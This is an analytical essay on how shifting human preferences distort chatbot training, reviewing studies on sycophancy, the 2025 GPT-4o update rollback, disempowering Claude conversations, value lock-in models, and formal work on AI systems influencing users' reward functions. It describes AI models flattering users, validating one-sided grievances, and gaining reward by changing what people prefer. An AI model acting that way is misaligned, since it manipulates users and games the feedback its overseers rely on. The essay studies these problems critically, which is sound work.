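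Suppose A's lead over B is q + s, where q is how much better A is as advice and s is how much raters like A for taking the user's side. If 60% of raters prefer B at first and 60% later prefer A, A's lead in log-odds rises from about −0.4 to +0.4. That rise of 0.8 could come entirely from q, because the chatbot now writes better replies of that kind, or entirely from s, because the raters have changed. The comparisons measure only the sum. If the developer pools equal numbers of comparisons from before and after the switch, A's lead is zero, which doesn't match the raters' preferences at either time. Showing the same raters an old pair of replies again would show whether they had changed, though not why.

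Raters may also disagree with each other. A 60% majority for B could mean that everyone leans slightly towards B, or that 60% always want B and 40% never do. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the different types of rater in a sample requires rankings of three or more replies, rather than comparisons of two. Without such rankings, a developer could easily miss that one type was becoming more common.

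Scores can change even when the raters and the replies being scored stay the same. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, this kind of training ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the average share of raters who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply B to reply A, and the developer adds a curt third reply, "just talk to him". If 90% prefer A to the curt reply but only 60% prefer B to it, A averages 65% and B averages 60%. A now ranks first, although most raters still prefer B to A.

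Later steps can magnify a small shift. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers reduce raters' answers to a majority vote, so a fall in support for B from 51% to 49% reverses the result. The last stage of training also has a setting, β, for how strongly to favour high-scoring replies. In an idealised version, training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score, and then rescales. If A and B start equally likely and β is 5, 60% support for B among raters gives the chatbot an 88% chance of choosing B. If support for B falls to 40%, that chance falls to 12%.

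### Choosing what changes you

People's choices can reward the same quality in an AI that influences them. In Ibrahim and colleagues' blind comparison, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic AI, mostly because they felt understood. In the three-week trial, feeling understood by the AI statistically accounted for 59% of the sycophantic version's effect on people's preference between AI and close friends or family as a source of advice. Greater certainty about what to do did not account for the effect.

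This analysis can't prove that feeling understood caused the change, since people who were already starting to like AI more might have rated it as more understanding. But if feeling understood did cause the change, a developer who trained a model on such choices would strengthen the quality that draws people away from their friends' advice.

Shi and colleagues similarly found in their experiments that people's expectations of emotional support and freedom from judgment predicted their choice of listener much better than their expectations of good advice did. A developer who treats these choices as evidence of good advice is therefore mostly measuring something else.

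Ratings can also drift while the chatbot stays the same. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, users of both the sycophantic and the neutral AI came to feel slightly more understood, although the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, users came to feel less connected and understood, although the warmth settings didn't change. A developer who compared early and late ratings would think that the first chatbot had improved and the second had got worse. Instead, participants may have become better at explaining themselves in the first trial, and may have become bored in the second.

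### What happened to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had started flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

OpenAI says it trains models on several reward signals at once, and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

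OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and went ahead because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval was a poor safeguard because training the model on it had partly caused the problem.

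The update lasted only a few days, so the episode isn't evidence that people's standards had changed. It is also unclear how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's later account gives an example, saying the company had been slow to recognise how many people were asking for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year before. A thumbs-up for a recipe probably means that it worked, while a thumbs-up for advice about a sister may mean only that the advice was pleasant to read. If personal conversations become more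 common, the average thumbs-up becomes weaker evidence of good advice, even if nobody's standards have changed.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. That is true, but letting people choose a personality wouldn't solve this problem if most chose as Ibrahim and colleagues' participants did.

### Ratings of conversations that could do harm

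Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has studied conversations that could "disempower" users by leading them to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions that go against their values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations.

Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic, the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. The overall rate of potentially disempowering conversations was highest for relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 9.5%. In some of these conversations, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "manipulative" after hearing one side of the story. Users usually asked for such verdicts and seldom questioned them.

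Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had made distorted value judgments or taken distorted actions. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave higher ratings than average. Ratings may therefore be least reliable when a chatbot has misled someone.

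The drop in ratings after people acted is less informative than it looks, because the researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret. Someone who has just written "I regretted it instantly" is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Training on preferences doesn't necessarily pass this bias on. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 conversations designed to draw disempowering replies from Claude, generated 32 replies to each, and picked the best using one of Anthropic's reward models, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. This didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common. The conversations were artificial and the grading was unreliable, but the result suggests that a carefully trained reward model can avoid the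 worst of users' bias without correcting it. Developers can also discourage such replies by training chatbots on written principles, as they already do.

Among conversations that users rated, the share that were potentially disempowering rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Even with access to the conversations, Anthropic couldn't tell whether users had changed or only the sample had. Users may have become more willing to discuss private matters, or different people may have started giving feedback. As Claude improved, users may also have had fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, which would make potentially disempowering conversations a larger share of those they rated.

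### Users and assistants that change together

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use mathematics and simulations to study what happens when users and their personal assistants keep changing each other. All three work at Google DeepMind, and their July paper tracks three things:

- V is what the user values now.
- M is the assistant's estimate of V.
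- E is what it would serve the user best to value in present conditions.

For example, V could be how quickly a woman thinks a friend should answer a worried message. E would be the expectation that works best given how people around her live, and it moves as their lives change. In its simplest form, the model updates M and V at each time step as follows:

new M = M + λ(V − M)

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

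The assistant's estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values. The user moves towards E at a rate w by learning from experience, but the assistant pulls her towards its estimate at a rate α. Because that estimate is an average of her past values, it holds her back when E is moving. The paper calls α "alignment strength", although it measures the assistant's influence. The full model adds the influence of other people and some random exploration.

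Suppose E moves at a steady speed v. In the long run, V and M move at the same speed, and the distances between all three stay fixed. For M to move by v each step, λ times its distance from the user must equal v, so the assistant trails the user by v/λ. The user also has to move by v each step, while the assistant pulls her back by αv/λ. So w times her lag behind E must equal v + αv/λ, which gives:

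user's lag = (α + λ) / (λw) × v

With the paper's default values of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the user lags 40 time steps behind E, compared with 20 without AI influence. The table gives the lag in time steps for three levels of influence.

| AI influence (α) | User behind E | Assistant behind E | Assistant behind user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 130 | 10 |

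The assistant stays 10 steps behind the user whatever α is. A company that checked only how well assistants matched their users would therefore get the same result for a harmless assistant as for one that had left its user 120 steps behind.

Tomašev and colleagues call the danger value lock-in, in which AI systems hold people to values they would otherwise have revised. In the basic model, though, the systems only delay the revision. After a single sudden change in E, the user's remaining distance from E eventually halves about every 32 steps if α is 0.1, and about every 89 steps if α is 0.5. In one of the paper's simulations, a strongly influenced population seems trapped after such a shock, but the simulation ran for only 150 steps.

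The numbers aren't forecasts, because a step could be a day or a year and the paper doesn't estimate α, λ or w from real people. The effect of a lag also depends on how fast E moves. At the default speed, a steady 40-step lag is a distance of only 0.08, on a scale where each value can range from −1 to 1. By the paper's formula, the user's values then serve her about 1.3% less well, compared with 0.3% for a 20-step lag.

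The problem shrinks when the assistant learns faster. If λ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the user's lag falls from 40 steps to 24. λ would be high for an assistant that updates its memory after every conversation and low for a chatbot that still relies on comparisons from two years ago.

### The trust trap

In the model, the probability that someone uses the assistant is e^(−γ × gap²), where the gap is the distance between M and V, and γ is how sensitive users are to it. Closeness to E doesn't affect this probability. People therefore keep using an assistant that is as out of date as they are, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. Their trust is miscalibrated because they judge the assistant by how much it agrees with them, when they should judge it by how well its advice works.

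Sycophancy makes the trap harder to leave because it hides the gap. The paper represents sycophancy with a number s, from 0 to just under 1, and multiplies γ by (1 − s). With the default γ of 5 and a gap of 0.3, a user has a 64% chance of using an honest assistant (s = 0). If s is 0.9, the chance rises to 96%, although the assistant understands the user no better.

The paper describes a loop in which trust leads to more use, more use gives the assistant more influence, and that influence keeps users trusting it. But the main equations leave out the link between use and influence. They keep α, the strength of the assistant's influence, constant, so it stays just as strong for someone who has almost stopped using the assistant. If α fell as use fell, people who noticed a widening gap would begin to escape that influence, and sycophancy would do more harm because it would keep them from noticing.

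### Which way does AI pull people?

The model assumes that values should move towards E. Tomašev and colleagues accept that this isn't always so, and that holding on to older values can protect people from harmful change. Suppose most people come to think that a nightly chatbot conversation is enough company for a widowed mother. E could then shift with them, and a daughter who still thinks she should visit would count as lagging. Her mother might be better off if an assistant held the daughter to her old standard.

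What works among friends also depends on what friends expect of each other, so E isn't really outside their control. In one extension, E moves partly towards the population's average values, so the delay slows society as well as individuals. With the other settings at their defaults, a pull of 0.05 reduces the speed at which norms change to a half of what it would be with no pull if there is no AI influence, and to a third if there is.

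A more serious problem is that the assistant in the basic model only pulls people towards their own past preferences. If E stops moving, the assistant's estimate catches up with the user and the pull disappears. In the chatbot trials, by contrast, people grew more willing to take personal matters to AI, moving towards what the AI offered rather than back to an earlier preference.

The paper's own evidence that AI influences people has the same limitation, since neither experiment it cites is an example of AI holding people to what they used to think. In one, writing with an opinionated AI changed people's views. In the other, conversations with AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average.

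One of the paper's extensions fits the trials better. It adds a fixed set of values, C, that pulls on the assistant's estimate. Tomašev and colleagues mean values that a developer has chosen, but C could also stand for what a chatbot happens to offer, such as endless patience. Suppose E is fixed at 0, C is at 1, and C pulls on the estimate as strongly as the user does. With λ and w at their defaults, the equations give these resting points:

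| AI influence (α) | User | Assistant's estimate | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In this version, the gap shrinks as influence grows. Checking the assistant against its user would mislead, because the assistant that had changed its user the most would appear to match her best. The change would also last as long as she kept using it, since nothing in the equations brings her back to 0.

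Faster learning still helps, because it keeps the assistant's estimate closer to the user and further from C. But if she has no other source of correction (w is zero), she ends up at C however fast the assistant learns. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest reducing the assistant's influence whenever a user falls far behind E, but a developer would first need a way to estimate E.

For care and trust, much of w probably comes from other people. A woman learns that she has been expecting too much of her sister when her sister tells her so, or when a friend describes what his own sister is like. AI can weaken this learning by filtering what people would otherwise find out for themselves. In another of the paper's extensions, half of what the user learns about the world passes through an assistant that reflects her past values back to her, and her lag in the basic model rises from 40 steps to 90.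 In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks saw others in person more often, which weakly suggests that ordinary use may already reduce w.

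## Which standards should AI learn when people's standards move?

A developer who could track every change in a person's idea of good advice would still have to decide which version to follow. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this decision mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They find no simple answer, even when they assume that the developer knows exactly how people's judgments change.

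Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of how an AI system chooses what to do. At each step the system takes an action, which changes the state of the world and earns a reward, and the system looks for the way of acting that earns the most reward in total. Normally one fixed function sets the rewards, but Carroll and colleagues use one function for each "cognitive state" the person could be in. A cognitive state includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects the person's judgment. In this dynamic-reward version, the AI's actions can change the person's cognitive state, and so change the function by which the person judges the AI.

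In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot about her arguments at work every week for ten weeks and scores its advice out of 10. At first she scores validating advice 4 and frank advice 6. After two weeks of validation, she would score them 8 and 5. A chatbot that always validates her gets 4 points a week for the first two weeks and 8 a week for the other eight, a total of 72. A chatbot that is always frank doesn't change her standard and gets 6 a week, a total of 60.

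| Standard used to judge all ten weeks | Validating advice | Frank advice |
|---|---|---|
| The one she holds each week | 72 | 60 |
| Her original one | 40 | 60 |
| Her later one | 80 | 50 |

If the developer adds up her scores as she gives them, the chatbot gets a higher total by changing her, as long as the period is longer than four weeks. Over H weeks, validation scores 8H − 8 points and frankness scores 6H. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two standards where people who change cannot change back. In these cases, if people would give higher scores on average once the system had changed them, changing them always produces a higher total over a long enough period.

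The total of 72 is also valid only if a point means the same thing in week one and week ten, and response shift could change what a point means. The woman can't protect her original standard by giving validation a score of −100, because her later self could give frankness the same score.

### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for what the system should aim for. The first five rules in the table differ in whose standard counts, and the last three limit how the system can influence people or how far ahead it looks. The third column assumes that the woman's standard would have stayed the same without the chatbot.

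| Rule | How it works | Advice it favours here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Judge each week by the standard she holds then | Validating | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Judge every week by the standard she ends with | Validating | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Judge every week by the standard she starts with | Frank | Can hold her to a standard she would have outgrown |
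| Natural shifts | Judge by the standards she would have held without AI | Frank | No credit for helping her improve on those standards |
| Privileged reward | Judge by one standard that the developer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| Constrained real-time reward | Use real-time reward, but only if her standards develop as they would have without AI | Frank | Can rule out almost everything useful |
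| Myopic reward | Consider only the next score | Frank | Overlooks later harm |
| ParetoUD | Do at least as well as no AI by every standard she could come to hold | Depends on how good "no AI" is | Often allows only inaction |

Using initial reward can still change people, even though it looks safe. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who longs to be a poet although the life would make him miserable. An assistant that served his original ambition would talk him into poetry and keep him at it after he had come to hate it. The rule also depends on which moment the developer treats as the start. If the woman first meets the chatbot after another one has flattered her for a month, initial reward permanently favours flattery. Retraining every few months might not help, because she would ask for more flattery each time.

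Privileged reward would solve the problem if developers could identify the right standard from the scores, but two more of the paper's examples suggest that they can't. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if an AI showed him some, he would come to want more. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges. Most people would object to what happens to Bob and many would approve of what happens to Diana, yet the two cases have the same scores, so no formula that uses only the scores can treat them differently.

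Myopic reward works well in the woman's case only because she prefers frankness at the start. Most participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' blind comparison picked the sycophantic AI, and a system that planned only one step ahead would flatter those people immediately. It would also serve clickbait, which people enjoy at first and later resent. A system must plan further ahead to take that resentment into account, but this also gives it more time to gain reward by changing people.

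ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability", is the researchers' proposal. Suppose that having no chatbot is worth 5 points a week to the woman by either standard. Frank advice then passes the test, and so does a mixture with up to five weeks of validation, which is more than enough to change her. If having no chatbot is worth 6 points a week, only leaving the chatbot switched off passes.

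Developers already follow rules like these, whether or not they mean to. Carroll and colleagues argue that training a recommendation system on clicks resembles real-time reward, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. The usual training of chatbots resembles final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered them or hidden something from them. If each reply counts as a single step, this training resembles myopic reward instead. These comparisons rely on generous simplifications, but they show that when people are asked to judge can determine whose standard counts.

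Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either reward unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Developers have to either accept a system that often does nothing or make difficult judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. I think the negative result is convincing, since one small counterexample is enough to show that a rule can fail, but these counterexamples don't show how often the rules would fail with real users.

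### Would the rule have allowed moral progress?

A good rule has to do more than protect people's existing standards. Many people once thought disabled adults were best looked after in institutions, where staff decided how they spent their days. Many now think good care means helping them live as they choose. People have also changed their minds about whether a man who nurses his dying male partner counts as family. An AI that had held everyone to the older standards would have served disabled and gay people badly. But in a table of scores, these changes could look just like the woman's, with a low score turning into a high one after some new experience.

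One alternative is to train AI on informed preferences, or what people would want if they knew the facts and thought clearly. This works fairly well when people change their views because of facts. A sister who wants her disabled brother in an institution because she believes he couldn't cope alone might change her mind after seeing him manage in his own flat.

However, nobody can put a rater into this ideal condition, and Carroll and colleagues cite work showing that it is impossible in general to infer people's biases from their behaviour. People also disagree about what clear thinking is. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) describes someone who won't raise a monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200 because they care much more about the present than about their retirement. Some theorists call this irrational, and others call it a legitimate priority. Developers would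 have the same trouble deciding whether a user is irrational to want comfort more than honesty after a bad day.

Asking people afterwards whether they are glad they changed doesn't solve this. Pettigrew imagines a government nudging him to adopt a child when he would rather stay child-free. He would come to love the child and be glad of the nudge, but only because it had changed his values. The woman might be just as glad that her chatbot had taught her to expect validation. Requiring people to approve of a change both before and after it happens would block these two changes, but it would also have blocked the change in a father who objected to gay couples until he got to know his son's boyfriend.

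### Norms for an adviser

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should aim to follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, rather than aim to satisfy preferences. Everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate and agree on those norms. If honesty is part of being a good adviser, the woman's chatbot should stay frank even after her score for frankness falls to 5.

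I think the norms of a role are the most useful of the alternatives for chatbots, because they give developers a reason to resist flattery that doesn't depend on what users currently enjoy. But those norms can be wrong. Until 1973, the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, so a chatbot that followed the professional norms of the time might have treated a man's love for his partner as a symptom.

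Requiring agreement should help, but only if the people affected take part. Disabled people rarely had much say in how institutions were run, and managers, doctors and relatives negotiating without them could have endorsed the old standard. Including disabled people would have made it harder to ignore their objections, though people who liked the existing norms might then have refused to agree to new ones.

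### Giving every self a vote

In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew suggests that a person facing a life-changing decision should think of themselves as a group of their past, present and future selves. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child would give some weight to the parent they might become. They might also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for them. Tomašev and colleagues cite this approach when they argue against freezing people's values.

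Pettigrew leaves the exact weights open, and the result in the woman's case depends on them. Suppose her later standard gets a share w of the vote. Validating advice is then worth 40(1 − w) + 80w points, while frank advice is worth 60 because it never produces the later standard. Validation wins if w is more than a half. If each standard's share depends on how many weeks she holds it, w is 0.8 and validation scores 72, the same as when the developer added up her scores. A company could therefore win the vote by changing her sooner, since she would hold the later standard for more weeks.

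Carroll and colleagues add that people who reset the weights at every decision may make plans they later abandon. Also, Pettigrew's theory is about people choosing to become someone new, not about a company choosing it for them, so it may be a sensible guide for someone considering adoption but a poor one for a developer.

Weighting can't account for moral learning either. It would give weight to the father's old objection to gay couples because he used to hold it, and to the woman's taste for flattery because she will later develop it.

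### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will influence people and propose limits on how it does so. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, and suggest five constraints:

- The system shouldn't deepen conflicts between the layers, for example by feeding a habit that undermines a long-term commitment.
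- People should be able to look back on what happened without much regret.
- Preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- The system shouldn't make people's factual errors worse when those errors shape what they want.
- When it is unclear what someone wants, the system should keep their options open.

The second constraint has the same problem as final reward, because the system has already changed the person looking back. The third would have caught the woman's case if the limit were tight enough, since her two scores moved by a total of five points in two weeks. But it would slow the father down just as much. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have developed without intervention is not enough when their existing preferences reflect discrimination. They suggest that the baseline could vary. For example,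 a developer might compare an AI tutor with a human one.

The fourth constraint separates the cases more than the others do. The chatbot may have convinced the woman that her colleague started every argument, a factual claim that is possibly false. The sister who thought her brother couldn't live alone was wrong about a fact, and correcting her would satisfy the constraint. But Kanwal and Tran apply it only to factual errors, so it doesn't help when two people agree on the facts and disagree about what a disabled person is owed. They also don't specify how large any of the limits should be.

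None of the four alternatives reliably separates moral learning from unwelcome influence. I think the best clue is how the change happened. Views of disability care changed partly because disabled people argued against institutions and showed that they could live outside them. People who changed their minds this way had heard from those affected and could have kept disagreeing. The woman's chatbot had only her side of the arguments. If she still held her new standard after a few frank conversations with her colleague and her sister, it would deserve more weight. This test is imperfect because people can hear every side and still be wrong, and a developer's records seldom show whom else a user has talked to.

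### What developers can do now

Developers can improve their data before settling these arguments. They could start by asking people who rarely use chatbots to judge the same replies as daily users. Differences between the groups would show where heavy use might have changed people's standards, though people who avoid chatbots may have had different standards all along. Randomly assigning people to go without AI would be more reliable but expensive. At the $40 a week paid in the two-week deactivation experiment, keeping 700 people off AI for six months would cost $728,000, and many would probably want more to give it up for that long.

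Even then, the comparison group would still read text written by AI and talk to friends who use it. It also wouldn't provide a neutral standard, because living without a technology has its own effects on what people know and want. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election reported greater well-being and became less polarised, but also followed the news less.

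Trials could also run for months instead of weeks. A developer could give a new version to a randomly chosen group of consenting users three months before everyone else, then ask both groups to judge the same replies from a friend. This would cost less than recruiting a separate sample, but the developer would have to keep the old version running and delay improvements for the people using it. The trial would compare two versions of a chatbot, so it would miss any effect that both had. Dropout would probably be an even bigger problem than in the month-long trials.

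A developer's cheapest measure is to record when a rater made each comparison in its preference data and roughly how much that person used chatbots. Every few months, the developer would show some old pairs of replies again, both to the original raters and to new ones. About 100 independent judgments on each occasion would usually be enough to detect a fall in support for a frank reply from 60% to 40%. Detecting a fall to 55% would take about 1,500.

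A developer could also train one reward model on older comparisons and another on recent ones, then have people examine the replies that the two models score differently. This would at least keep the developer from adopting the newest standard automatically. The main drawback is the risk to raters' privacy, because records of chatbot use can be revealing. Old pairs of replies can also go out of date, as vignettes can. The dates of the comparisons can help show that standards have changed, but not whether the change is an improvement.

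Finally, developers could measure outcomes other than approval. A month after the woman asks about an argument, they could ask her whether she and her colleague are speaking again, whether she acted on the advice, and whether she has talked to anyone else about it. Follow-up is slow, and many people won't answer. The colleague's account would be a useful check on hers, but getting it would mean telling him that she had discussed him with a chatbot.

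Choosing the outcomes also requires judging what is good for people. More time with family is usually a good sign, but not for a woman whose husband sneers at her. Once a developer trains a chatbot to improve these answers, the chatbot may learn to change the answers without improving the outcomes. It would be wise to keep some measures out of training and use them only as checks.
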